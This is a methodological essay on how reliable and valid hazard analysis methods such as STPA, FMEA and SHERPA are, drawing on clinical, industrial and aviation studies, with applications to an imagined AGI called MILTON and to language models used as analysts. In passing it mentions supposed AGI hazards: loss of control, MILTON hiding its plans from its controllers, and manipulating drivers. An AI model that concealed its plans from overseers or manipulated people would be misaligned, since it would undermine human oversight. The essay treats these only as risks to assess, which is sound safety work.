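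The psychiatrists' disagreement was largely systematic. On the scale for how clearly the AI acknowledged its limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4. Averaging those scores would give a 3, which matches neither standard.

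The intraclass correlation is low partly because some raters hardly varied their scores, and the average deviation across all the scales was only about half a point. Disagreement was only 0.14 points greater for responses about suicide than for those about ADHD. The paper defines 5 as the best score on every scale but later uses high harm scores to mean more harm, so it is unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist considered the responses the most harmful or the least.

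The disagreement about the AI's limits is still clear, and a similar one could easily arise with AGI. For example, one analyst might rate MILTON manipulating drivers into leaving their cars at home as a severe hazard, while another might rate it as mild because fewer people would die on the roads. Adding more raters wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but the analysts could at least write down what they count as severe before they begin.

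### Where the differences come from

The ammonia project provides the best evidence about why estimates differ, because the same teams repeated their estimates after the organisers changed the assumptions. In the first round, the length of 10-inch pipe that teams considered ranged from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. Once everyone used the same values, the highest estimate was six times the lowest instead of 20,000 times, so much of the apparent disagreement about the plant's safety was about what to include.

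AGI analysts could use the same two-round design. Two teams would list hazards separately, compare their assumptions, agree on a common set and then list hazards again. If the second pair of lists matched much better, the main problem would have been the description of the system; if not, it would have been the method or the analysts. The second round would need to concentrate on new entries, because people who had seen each other's lists would tend to copy from them.

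Some of the variation came from definitions. For the large refrigerated tank at the ammonia plant, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. The teams' estimates of how far a deadly concentration of ammonia would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues gave scenario definition five stars for its contribution to uncertainty, and gave differences in hazard identification two. "Loss of control" is at least as vague, since it could mean anything from an AGI ignoring one instruction to nobody ever being able to switch it off again.

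The level of detail can matter as much. The truck arm estimates stayed far apart because one team divided the event into four causes. Published failure rates existed for only one of these, a mechanical break, so the team's guesses about the other three largely determined its result. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make errors, has had a similar problem. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes a European exercise with 15 teams from 11 countries. The organisers needed three rounds to get the teams working at levels of detail similar enough to compare their results.

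It is harder to tell how much variation comes from the method and how much from the people using it. An international study of human reliability methods could not separate the two because it usually had only one team per method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) later compared predictions with the performance of real crews in a nuclear plant simulator. At least two teams used each method, which let the researchers see where people applied the same method differently (Liao, *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance*). The published analyses of AGI don't allow this comparison.

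There is less evidence about training, time and facilitation. The diaries kept by teams in the US study showed large differences in time spent, but a team that spends longer may also differ in other ways. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggests more training as a remedy but does not compare people who had different amounts of it. The most relevant result on facilitation, from Ashley and Armitage, shows that discussion can change a team's ratings, but not whether a different facilitator would have led the team to a different list.

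### Whether experts would agree more

One objection to the 30-analyst test is that the participants were novices. None reported more than a low level of expertise in AcciNet, two did in STAMP-CAST, and eight did in AcciMap. They had about six hours of training in total across the three methods. People who have just learned a method will probably apply it inconsistently, and the researchers propose repeating the test with highly trained analysts, or with a full day of training for each method.

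However, 18 of the 30 reported medium or high expertise in analysing accidents, and 24 had a postgraduate degree. Many of the people asked to assess a future AI system would probably be like them, knowledgeable about safety or AI but new to the method.

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, a companion study by Hulme, compared analyses by safety practitioners with an expert analysis and did not find satisfactory validity for any of the same three methods. The practitioners' lack of skill could explain this result, but so could disagreement among experts, which a single expert analysis can't reveal.

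Experience has not eliminated disagreement in the studies that compared experienced people directly. Carvalho and Melo found no relevant difference in agreement between experts and non-experts, or between people with and without practical experience, although their groups were small. The ammonia teams, who did this work professionally, still produced frequency estimates that differed by factors of thousands. The psychiatrists were also certified specialists. However, these results are mostly about ratings and estimates, and the ammonia teams did agree on the main hazards. Experienced STPA analysts working separately from the same description might still produce much more similar lists than novices do.

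Nobody has experience of running an AGI, although an analyst can have years of practice with STPA and a road engineer can know a great deal about traffic. Training could help analysts fill in the prompts more consistently, but it would do less to make them agree on questions such as whether MILTON would hide its plans from its controllers. Many of the most serious entries depend on such questions.

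## Whether the lists contain the right hazards

Two analysts can agree on a list that omits important hazards, so researchers have also compared hazard lists with outside evidence. Another analysis is the weakest evidence because it may have the same gaps. Incident reports are better, and errors counted by observers are better still. The strongest evidence is a hazard that analysts recorded before it caused problems. For an AGI, only comparison with another analysis is possible today, so the stronger evidence comes from studies of clinics, vending machines and aircraft.

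### Agreement with a benchmark

McCormack and colleagues ran the published test closest to an analysis of an imagined AGI, because their system was also hypothetical. The system involved hazardous manual tasks, meaning physical work that can injure people. Four analysts each applied one method: STPA, EAST-BL, Net-HARMS or FRAM, which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. When the researchers scored each analysis against a benchmark, the STPA analysis had the highest hit rate, the highest MCC and the second lowest false alarm rate.

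This is weak evidence that STPA is the best of the four methods, because only one person used each. The STPA analyst may have been more careful than the others or known more about manual work. Even if the methods were equally good, one analyst would probably have come first, making that analyst's method look superior. The 2022 test, which used groups of participants, found no clear winner among three of these methods. A better design would have several analysts use each method, or have each analyst use all four on different systems.

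The benchmark was also an analysis, so the scores depend on the people who made it. If they tend to think in terms of commands and feedback, their benchmark will probably favour STPA. The workplace is hypothetical, so nobody can inspect it to settle such doubts. A benchmark for manual work can at least draw on experience of how lifting and carrying cause injuries in many similar workplaces. A benchmark for MILTON would draw on experience of roads and computers, but also on guesses about the AGI.

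Finding experts to check a list can be hard even when the system exists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed up the two hospital teams that had used FMEA to study the use of two antibiotics. They asked 56 other members of staff to review the results, and three replied, all senior doctors. One questioned the evidence for the scoring scales, and another had no criticisms. Only the third pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age.

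### Two workshops on one clinic

In the warfarin clinic experiment, Potts and colleagues compared the SWIFT and HFMEA lists without treating either as correct. Nobody in either group had used such methods before. The facilitators ran the SWIFT workshop first and the HFMEA workshop later the same day, so anything they carried over would have made the lists more alike.

The lists still differed greatly. On the SWIFT list, 33 of the 61 risks had no full or partial match on the HFMEA list, and 42 of the 72 HFMEA risks had no match on the SWIFT list. The table shows how the overlap varied between steps of the clinic's work.

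| Step | SWIFT risks | Fully matched | HFMEA risks | Fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the patient list | 16 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Invite the patient | 7 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Schedule the appointment | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Measure how fast the blood clots | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Decide the dose and the next appointment | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Conclude the appointment | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

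The groups agreed most about the blood test, a short procedure with a definite result, and much less about deciding the dose, which takes judgement. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to four of its dosing risks and none of its blood test risks. The numbers for each step are small, but if the pattern is general, groups would probably agree poorly about the hazards of an AGI, because most of what an AGI would do is closer to deciding a dose than to taking a blood test.

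The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it sent forward for further analysis. Five of them had only a partial match on the SWIFT list, and seven had none, including a pharmacist recording the wrong dose. The HFMEA list covered the SWIFT group's main risks slightly better. The SWIFT group picked out three risks as especially important, and two of them were on the HFMEA list, although the HFMEA group hadn't rated them as high risks. The third, a failure or delay in referring a patient, was broad and overlapped with several narrower HFMEA risks.

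Potts and colleagues argue that both methods are meant to find all the significant risks, so if their results differ substantially, at least one method is not valid. They acknowledge that the difference could also come from the people, since each method had a different group, but reply that a structured method is supposed to produce similar results whoever uses it. That seems right from the point of view of somebody who has received only one list. A clinic that had held only the SWIFT workshop would have had no full match for any of the 12 risks, whether the cause was the method or the group.

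### What both workshops missed

Researchers and staff had already studied the clinic's risks by investigating the root causes of critical incidents, interviewing people who worked there and observing the service. A governance board also met regularly to discuss problems. The incident investigations and interviews strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors, but both workshops largely missed these risks.

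The main reason was the task diagram, which covered only the work the clinic directly controlled. Neither group therefore had a step that would have prompted questions about communication with other services. The diagram also had nowhere to record whether the rooms were suitable or whether the machine that measures clotting worked correctly. Potts and colleagues suggest that analysing the functions a service has to fulfil might handle such hazards better than analysing steps, which is an argument for methods like WDA-BN.

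But the diagram doesn't explain every omission. It included the blood test, and taking blood carries risks of infection and needle injury, yet neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety. The two lists agreed more on this step than on any other, so high agreement didn't mean that the groups had found all the obvious hazards.

Sometimes a group thought of a problem and then dropped it. Earlier work at the clinic had identified patients' understanding of their treatment as a central safety issue. The HFMEA group discussed it but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis. One narrow version, a patient not understanding a new dose, reached the list.

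The participants' confidence was a poor guide to these gaps. Nine of the ten said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care.

The researchers made the comparison with the earlier work informally, without counting matches, which weakens it. One of them had also helped lead the incident investigations and so knew what the workshops might have missed. However, other research supports the same conclusion. Potts and colleagues cite a 2009 hospital study in which Kessels-Habraken and colleagues found that prospective methods identify different risks from retrospective ones and gave guidance on combining the two.

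Analysts should treat the scope of an analysis as provisional. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope instead of rejecting them, and to review them regularly to see whether the scope should change. They also say that analysts should justify the scope using other evidence, such as past incidents.

The MILTON team drew a similar boundary when it broke only the links that had MILTON at one end. If the clinic is a guide, some of the worst hazards may involve links between other organisations. No incident investigation can confirm this for MILTON, but analysts could study past incidents at the organisations it would join or replace, such as today's traffic control centres. If many of those incidents began with a misunderstanding between, for example, the police and a road authority, a diagram without that link is too narrow.

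### Hospital lists and incident reports

Shebl and colleagues also checked the two FMEA teams' work against incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 52 reports involving the two antibiotics, 22 remained after they excluded those outside the scope of the analysis, such as incidents involving children or dialysis patients.

The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59%. Seven of the nine incidents they hadn't foreseen were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The other two were prescriptions with the wrong route for giving the drug. Adding one entry, "the patient doesn't get the dose", would have raised the share to 91%. A percentage based on so few types of event depends heavily on whether the analysts happened to think of the common ones.

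The teams left out the most commonly reported failure even though they met in 2009, after the incidents had happened. They only had to think of things that had already gone wrong where they worked, not predict the future. They also knew how the work was done. A researcher who shadowed pharmacists for two weeks, watched nurses prepare the drugs and attended ward rounds recorded the same main steps as the teams had.

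A stricter set of prompts might have helped. STPA and Net-HARMS both prompt analysts to consider an action that doesn't happen, and for a nurse giving an antibiotic, that prompt leads almost directly to an omitted dose. For this kind of hazard, a systematic method should do better than unaided experience, provided the action is in the diagram.

The incident reports are an imperfect reference because many failures go unreported. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system captured only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports identified only 1% of prescribing errors. The 59% is therefore a share of reported failures, which may differ from the failures that happened. Most of the failures on the teams' lists had no matching incident report, but some had probably happened without anybody reporting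 them, so the lack of a report doesn't show that a listed failure is a false alarm.

The ratings did not match the reports well either. Staff had described the harm in the matching incidents as minor or none, while the FMEA teams had mostly given the same failures severity scores between five and seven out of ten. The teams also expected most of these failures to happen at least once a month, but the staff who reported the incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst effects because they were rating potential failures, while staff who filed reports had seen what happened to the patient. Underreporting can't directly explain the difference in expected frequency, but staff who rarely see a failure reported may well think it rare.

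Analysts of an imagined AGI may have good reason to assume the worst about loss of control. The omission is more worrying for them. If people can overlook the most commonly reported failure in work they do every day, a team that has never seen an AGI could easily overlook an ordinary failure, especially if the literature has drawn its attention to dramatic ones.

### Predicting errors at a vending machine

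Tests against directly observed errors have produced more encouraging results. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked 108 students to predict the mistakes people would make when using a 50p coin to buy a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine. After all the students had received a lecture and a video about human error, a third relied on their own judgement, a third had an hour's training in SHERPA and a third had an hour's training in TAFEI.

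For each step of a task, SHERPA users choose from a list of ways the step could go wrong. TAFEI users draw a diagram of the machine's states, such as waiting for a coin, and look for changes between states that the machine allows but the customer doesn't want.

The researchers secretly watched 75 purchases and saw nine types of error. Students who used SHERPA or TAFEI predicted more of these errors than students who relied on their own judgement. The SHERPA group predicted more of them than the TAFEI group but also made more false predictions. Stanton and Baber think that novices using SHERPA would rather predict an error that never happens than miss one, because the technique offers up to ten possible errors for each action. They warn that too many false predictions could ruin a technique's credibility. STPA and EAST-BL also encourage analysts to generate many entries, so they may have the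 same problem.

In an earlier study, Baber and Stanton tested similar predictions by observing over 300 purchases at London Underground ticket machines. An analysis with SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, nine of which occurred, and one with TAFEI predicted ten, all of which occurred. Making the predictions took far less time than getting a comparable result by observation. Only two analysts took part, both experts in the techniques, so the study doesn't show how well most people would do.

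*Error analysis of ticket vending machines* compared three machines at London stations in two periods, five years apart. Error categories from a brief inspection accounted for most of the differences between machines and between periods, but some errors remained unexplained.

*Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar test of the Human Error Template, a technique designed for aircraft cockpits. Analysts predicted the errors that pilots reported making while landing a highly automated airliner. Those who used the template did better than those who used SHERPA or either of two other techniques.

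These results show that people can correctly predict errors using systematic methods, although SHERPA did poorly on the radio-cassette machine in Stanton and Young's study. But the conditions in all these tests were much more favourable than they would be for analysing an AGI.

One advantage the students had was that the task and the machine were fixed. Those who used a technique received a finished diagram of the steps in buying chocolate, and the TAFEI group also received a diagram of the machine's states. Stanton and Baber say that errors should be predictable if the analyst knows the activity and the characteristics of the product. Someone analyzing a future AGI knows neither, and an AGI that can make its own plans may carry out a task in a way that no diagram shows.

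The students were also experienced users of the vending machine, so they could remember their own mistakes. No AGI analyst has comparable memories.

The errors were also common. On the Underground, 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 purchases, and no new types appeared after 75. Watching 75 purchases is therefore a good way to find common errors, but it gives only about a 7% chance of seeing an error that happens once in 1,000 purchases. Stanton and Baber say they aim to predict the most likely or most annoying errors, not necessarily all of them. For an AGI, a rare event could matter more than all the common ones together. A technique that is good at predicting common errors, such as pressing the wrong button, may be bad at predicting rare events, and these experiments did not test how well the techniques predict them.

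The results carry over better to the people around an AGI than to the AGI's own choices. If its operators use a control panel with fixed buttons and procedures, SHERPA or TAFEI could probably identify many of the mistakes they would make, such as suspending the wrong copy of the system.

### An engine flaw found before it caused trouble

The strongest evidence for STPA comes from software that protects airliners from an engine stuck at high thrust. On the ground, such an engine can push an aircraft off the runway, so the software shuts it down, but shutting down an engine in flight could be catastrophic.

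*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an analysis of one such system at Rolls-Royce, which an engineer presented in 2014. Rolls-Royce had already designed and reviewed the system by the usual methods and flown it for two years. The analysis identified 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. It also found a single failure with catastrophic effects that the earlier assessments had missed.

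vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, show how the method leads to such a flaw. The control action is the command to shut down an engine. Asking when giving this command would be unsafe leads to the entry that the software gives it while the aircraft is in flight. The analysts then ask why the software would do that. It would have to treat the aircraft as being on the ground and the engine as stuck, which it infers from high actual thrust and low commanded thrust. The last question is how it could receive misleading information when no component has failed.

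By working through such questions, analysts found ways the software could shut down both engines. In one, three systems interacted, without any failure, to shut down the engines if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. An analysis that considered only broken parts would have missed this.

Other aircraft had similar software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved without STPA. In 2016 the software on one of them shut down both engines, and in 2018 it happened again on another flight. Neither event caused an accident. In 2018 the crew landed but couldn't restart the engines, and maintenance staff found no failed component. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, both events happened exactly as the STPA analysts had predicted, and the changes made after the 2018 event matched solutions the analysts had proposed years earlier.

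This is evidence of predictive validity because the analysis came before the events. It covered an equivalent system rather than the one that failed, but that makes the result more relevant to AGI, since any early analysis of AGI will also cover a different system from the one somebody eventually builds. The prediction was also specific, and "the software shuts down both engines because it wrongly concludes that they are stuck" is much less likely to match an event by luck than "loss of control".

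### The regulators' evaluation

The FAA then sponsored a broader evaluation. Specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA took a short course in STPA and applied it to real systems that regulators had already approved. Another team collected data on what had gone wrong with those systems in operation. To guard against hindsight, the specialists did not see the data until they had finished. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the specialists found real safety flaws that professional teams using the standard methods had overlooked.

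They also report that when other organisations used the engine software as a test case, people with standard STPA training consistently found its flaws. If so, STPA may be more reliable on a detailed technical design than the tests with novices suggest.

The evaluation does not report how many hazards the specialists listed, how many of these turned out to be wrong, or how many of the problems in operation were missing from their lists. Nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate from a few successes alone. The length of the lists also matters, because a match with a real event means more if it comes from a list of 50 entries than from a list of 5,000.

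Much of the published evidence comes from a survey of the participants' opinions. For example, 69% thought that STPA would catch the problems behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice, 6% disagreed, and 25% gave no answer. These percentages fit 11, one and four people out of 16. By then the causes of the crashes were well known, and the project had included long discussions of them, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the participants would have found the problems beforehand. Thomas, the evaluation's lead author, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. An independent count would be more convincing, although his involvement doesn't make the findings wrong.

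The evaluation's appendix lists 60 other published uses of STPA in aviation, many of them favourable. On one helicopter project, analysts found hazards that were missing from the standard assessment and others that it had wrongly rated as low severity. At the aircraft maker Embraer, analysts of a smoke control system found accident scenarios that the standard methods had not covered. Like the warfarin clinic study, these cases compare methods, so they show that STPA adds entries to the list of hazards but not that every added entry is real. The published cases may also be more favourable than typical ones, because companies don't have to tell regulators when they use STPA or what they find, and people have less reason to present an analysis that found nothing new.

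Even so, the engine case is hard to dismiss, because engineers at Rolls-Royce thought the findings serious enough to change a finished design. They could do this without waiting for an accident because the software's rules already existed, so they could check whether a certain movement of the levers would meet the conditions for a shutdown. MILTON's description contains no mechanism that would make it hide its plans from its controllers or prevent it from doing so, so nobody can check that hazard in the same way.

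The engine result is therefore most relevant to the ordinary software and procedures that people would put around an AGI. Suppose the hospital plans to suspend its ordering AI automatically whenever spending doubles within an hour. The hospital can write this rule in full before it has the AI, and STPA analysts can ask when a suspension would be unsafe. They might find that it would be unsafe during a major accident, when patients need the sudden rise in orders. The hospital could confirm that flaw by checking the rule against its past spending, whatever the AI turned out to be like.

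## Adding analysts and language models, and estimating what is still missing

An analyst who misses half the hazards can still be useful as one of several, because another may notice what the first overlooks. Adding analysts to a study of an imagined AGI is fairly easy, since each needs only the written description, and language models cost almost nothing to add. Whether the final list improves depends on how differently the analysts think and which entries the organisers keep.

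### Pooling the work of poor analysts

Dallat and colleagues tested pooling with Net-HARMS, the method that looks for interactions between risks. *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (Dallat, 2018) describes the two groups of participants as human factors researchers and practitioners who run outdoor activities. Dallat and Salmon wrote the reference analysis, and other experts reviewed it.

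Individual participants in both groups did poorly against this reference. Pooling the participants' analyses improved validity significantly, and the researchers concluded that Net-HARMS achieves high validity when used this way. The experts considered many of the false alarms credible risks, so the pooled list may have been better than its score.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, found only weak to moderate reliability and validity for the same method. This is compatible with the pooling result because they tested how consistent and accurate analysts are when working alone.

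Some of the improvement from pooling is automatic, because a pooled list contains every reference hazard that any participant found, so its hit rate can't be lower than the best participant's. Dallat and Salmon also helped design Net-HARMS, so the scores partly measure how closely participants thought like the method's designers.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues against pooling because it also collects false alarms, since "aggregating noise produces more of it". It advises looking for problems that recur across analyses, which means keeping only the entries that several analysts agree on.

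### What pooling does to hits and false alarms

A worked example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose five analysts separately study the hospital's ordering AI, which has 100 real hazards. Another 300 candidates are plausible but aren't hazards. Each analyst has a 0.4 chance of listing any given real hazard and a 0.1 chance of listing any given false candidate, and the analysts' choices are independent.

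A pooled list that keeps every entry has a 0.92 chance of including a given real hazard, because the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The list also has a 0.41 chance of including a given false candidate, because the chance that all five leave it out is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

A stricter rule keeps only the entries that at least two analysts listed. The chance that exactly one analyst lists a real hazard is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 0.26. Subtracting this from 0.92, the chance that at least one analyst lists it, leaves a 0.66 chance that the rule keeps it. The same calculation for a false candidate gives 0.08.

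| Entries kept | Chance of keeping a real hazard | Chance of keeping a false one | Real entries | False entries | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst's list | 0.40 | 0.10 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Listed by at least one of five | 0.92 | 0.41 | 92 | 123 | 43% |
| Listed by at least two | 0.66 | 0.08 | 66 | 24 | 73% |
| Listed by at least three | 0.32 | 0.01 | 32 | 3 | Over 90% |

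Keeping every entry more than doubles the number of real hazards on the list, which fits Dallat and colleagues' result. It also quadruples the number of false entries, so a larger share of the list is false, as the opposing argument implies.

A single validity score can hide this. The Matthews correlation coefficient rises from 0.34 for one analyst to 0.45 for the full pool, even though most pooled entries are false. It reaches 0.60 if the organisers keep only the entries with at least two supporters. That list also has more real hazards and fewer false ones than a single analyst's.

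How much pooling helps depends on the analysts' skill. If each analyst had a 0.25 chance of listing any given real hazard and the same chance of listing any given false candidate, pooling five analysts' lists would only make the list longer, because it would contain 76% of the real hazards and 76% of the false candidates.

### Choosing which entries to keep

The two rules differ only in how they treat entries that a single analyst listed. The example has 124 such entries, 26 real and 98 false. Keeping them makes sense if missing a real hazard is more than about four times as bad as dealing with a false one.

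The organisers should probably keep every entry if the next step is a ten-minute check by an engineer, but they should want a second analyst to support each entry if every one leads to an expensive safeguard. They can also keep the full list and record how many analysts named each entry, so that reviewers can start with the best supported ones.

For an AGI, missing a hazard such as loss of control could be far more than four times as bad as checking a false entry, which favours keeping every entry. However, the figure of four assumes 300 plausible false candidates, and nobody knows the number for an AGI. If there were 3,000, the 26 real hazards that only one analyst listed would be mixed in with 984 false ones.

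The number of supporters required should rise with the number of analysts. A pool of 20 that kept every candidate proposed by any member would include 88% of the false candidates. If it required five supporters, it would include 95% of the real hazards and only 4% of the false ones. So a large group's list can include more real hazards and fewer false ones than a small group's, if its members are independent.

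These calculations also assume that every analyst is equally able to see every hazard. But a nurse might be the only person in the group who knows that staff borrow medicines from another ward, and requiring a second supporter would delete that hazard. Counting supporters works best when analysts have similar knowledge and their lists differ mainly because of lapses of attention. When the organisers have chosen people for their different knowledge, they should ask the person who listed an unsupported hazard to explain it before deciding whether to remove it.

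Differences in knowledge may have helped in the Net-HARMS research. In *Beyond Likelihood and Consequence*, a set of slides about the project, Dallat suggests that people with both outdoor experience and human factors expertise appear to identify more risks. Dallat's thesis concludes that having multiple analysts is central to finding the largest number of credible risks.

### When the analysts share a blind spot

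Now suppose that all five analysts miss the same 30 of the 100 real hazards, perhaps because the diagram leaves out part of the system. Each analyst still finds 40 hazards on average, all from the other 70. The full pool then contains 69 real hazards instead of 92, and adding more analysts of the same kind cannot raise it above 70.

No one could detect the analysts' common blind spot from their lists. It would make the analysts seem more reliable, because any two lists would have about 23 real hazards in common on average, compared with 16 without the blind spot.

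A shared mistake is just as hard to remove. If all five analysts have read that an AGI without instructions will invent its own goals, all five may list this as a hazard, and the entry will then pass any test based on how many analysts listed it, even if the claim is false.

Adding analysts to a study of MILTON would therefore help most if they differed from the original eight researchers. Traffic controllers, security specialists and people who doubt the usual predictions about AGI would be good candidates. The organisers could also ask some of them to draw their own networks before seeing the published ones, so that they wouldn't repeat the same omissions.

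### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose somebody catches 72 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 23 of the next 61 fish have marks, about 38% of the fish in the lake are probably marked, so the lake has about 190 fish.

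Potts and colleagues applied this to the two workshops on the warfarin clinic. The 72 HFMEA risks take the place of the marked fish, and the 61 SWIFT risks are the second catch. They used Chapman's version of the formula, which adds and subtracts ones to correct for small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. With 23 shared entries, the result is 73 × 62 / 24 − 1, or about 188. Potts and colleagues reported 190 because they counted each partial match as half, which made the number shared slightly less than 23. Together the lists held about 110 distinct risks (72 + 61 − 23), so the estimate implies that about 80 risks were on neither list.

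The estimate depends on which matches count. If only full matches count, the lists share 16 or 17 risks and the estimated total is between 250 and 265. If every partial match counts as a full one, they share 28 to 30 and the estimated total is between 145 and 155. Even if the matching is exactly right, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 140 to 240.

The method also depends on several assumptions:

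- both groups are searching the same unchanged set of hazards
- what one group finds doesn't affect what the other finds
- every hazard is equally easy to find
- every entry is a real hazard

The third assumption is almost certainly false. Groups tend to find the same easy hazards, so their lists overlap more than Chapman's formula assumes, and its estimate is too low. Suppose a clinic has 200 hazards, and each of two groups has a 0.6 chance of finding each of the 100 obvious ones and a 0.1 chance of finding each of the 100 obscure ones. Each list would have about 70 entries, and the two would share about 37, nearly all of them obvious. The formula would then estimate a total of about 132 hazards instead of 200.

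The shared task diagram at the warfarin clinic has a similar effect, because it directed both groups to the same steps. The facilitators led both workshops and may have added to this effect. Suppose five of the 23 shared risks were on the HFMEA list only because a facilitator steered the discussion towards them. Without those five, the lists would have had 67 and 61 entries with 18 in common, and the estimate would have been about 221 instead of 188.

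False entries have the opposite effect and raise the estimate, because two groups rarely make the same unusual mistake. In the earlier example, each of the five analysts lists 40 real hazards and 30 false ones, and any two analysts share, on average, 16 real hazards and three false ones. For two such lists, the formula gives 251 hazards, although there are only 100. If the false entries were removed first, it would give 98.

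All ten workshop participants thought their workshop had identified realistic hazards. This is some reassurance that the clinic's estimate isn't badly inflated, but they were judging their own work. The total of 190 could be too low or too high, depending on how many of the entries are real.

The estimate doesn't cover hazards outside the workshops' scope. The 190 doesn't include failures of communication with family doctors, which the task diagram left out. Both groups also missed possible mismatches between the clinic's electronic record and the paper record that patients keep. The estimate is therefore best understood as the number of risks that many more workshops like these would eventually list if they used the same diagram.

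The same calculation would be possible for MILTON. If a second team listed 300 hazards and 100 of them matched the original 363 entries, the formula would give a total of about 1,080. Nobody could tell how much of that total came from missing hazards and how much from false entries. The small overlap would still be a useful warning, because it would mean that the original list was very incomplete, that many entries on the two lists were wrong, or both. A large overlap would be less informative, since the two teams could have worked from the same description or read the same material about AGI.

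### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in every prompt of a hazard analysis without getting tired, so it's natural to use several as extra analysts. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers about language models in safety engineering. The largest group of 38 papers relied mainly on carefully written prompts. These studies showed that models quickly produce useful candidate hazards, but they also reported generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and missed rare hazards. Missing rare hazards is a serious weakness when analyzing AGI, because a single rare event could matter most.

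Tetteh and colleagues built software that guides a language model through STPA. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, and the software then creates every prompt that follows from them. The model must answer each prompt or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents skipped prompts, which are one source of human inconsistency.

One study had five language models, each from a different company, analyze an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe control actions, an average of 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, an average of 183.

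Much of this difference probably comes from the control structures. Each control action has four prompts and each prompt allows one answer, so 183 answers require at least 46 control actions, while 45 answers could come from as few as 12. If so, the models resemble human analysts, who also agree less when they have to draw the connections themselves.

The number of unsafe control actions was fairly stable across reruns. Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses with two other random seeds for four of the models, which gave 12 combinations of model and system. In 11 of them, the standard deviation of the number of unsafe control actions was no more than 12% of the average. The entries may still have differed between runs, because this comparison covers only the length of the lists.

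The wording of the description also affected the number of entries. In another test, two models analysed the hazard analysis software itself, using three descriptions of the same components. They produced 48 unsafe control actions from the original 227-word description, 80 from a 490-word version and 60 from a 66-word version. Anyone who uses models to analyse an imagined AGI should therefore try several descriptions of it.

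Comparing the lists was also difficult. An early version of the software matched entries by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. A later version compared the words in each entry, but its match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of software that compares meanings.

An error of that size would ruin a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose two models each list 100 hazards. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 485 hazards if the matching software finds 20 in common, but about 143 if it finds 70. People should therefore check a sample of the matches before relying on any count of hazards that several models agree on.

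Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers have not scored the analyses. The results therefore show how much the models wrote and how consistently, but not whether 183 entries were better than 45.

### Comparing models with experts

The largest comparison with expert work comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analysis cases that certified engineers produced for real projects, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. In every case the car produces unrequested drive force, while the speed, road, weather and other traffic vary. The model had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, then rate the risk using the industry's safety standard.

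With three worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for identifying who was at risk. No model scored above 0.20 on whether the hazardous event followed the experts' causal chain and fitted the situation. Another language model gave these scores, but they agreed well with engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 answers. Wu and colleagues say that the models generally did well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 0.20 or lower. The descriptions may have sounded plausible without matching what the experts thought would happen.

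The models also had difficulty rating risk, with a best score across the risk classes of 0.261 out of 1. Asking them to write out their reasoning first often made the ratings worse. Among the cases that experts had placed in the three higher risk classes that appear in the data, the share that models put in the lowest class rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An analyst who used these ratings to shorten a hazard list would have dropped many entries that the experts considered important.

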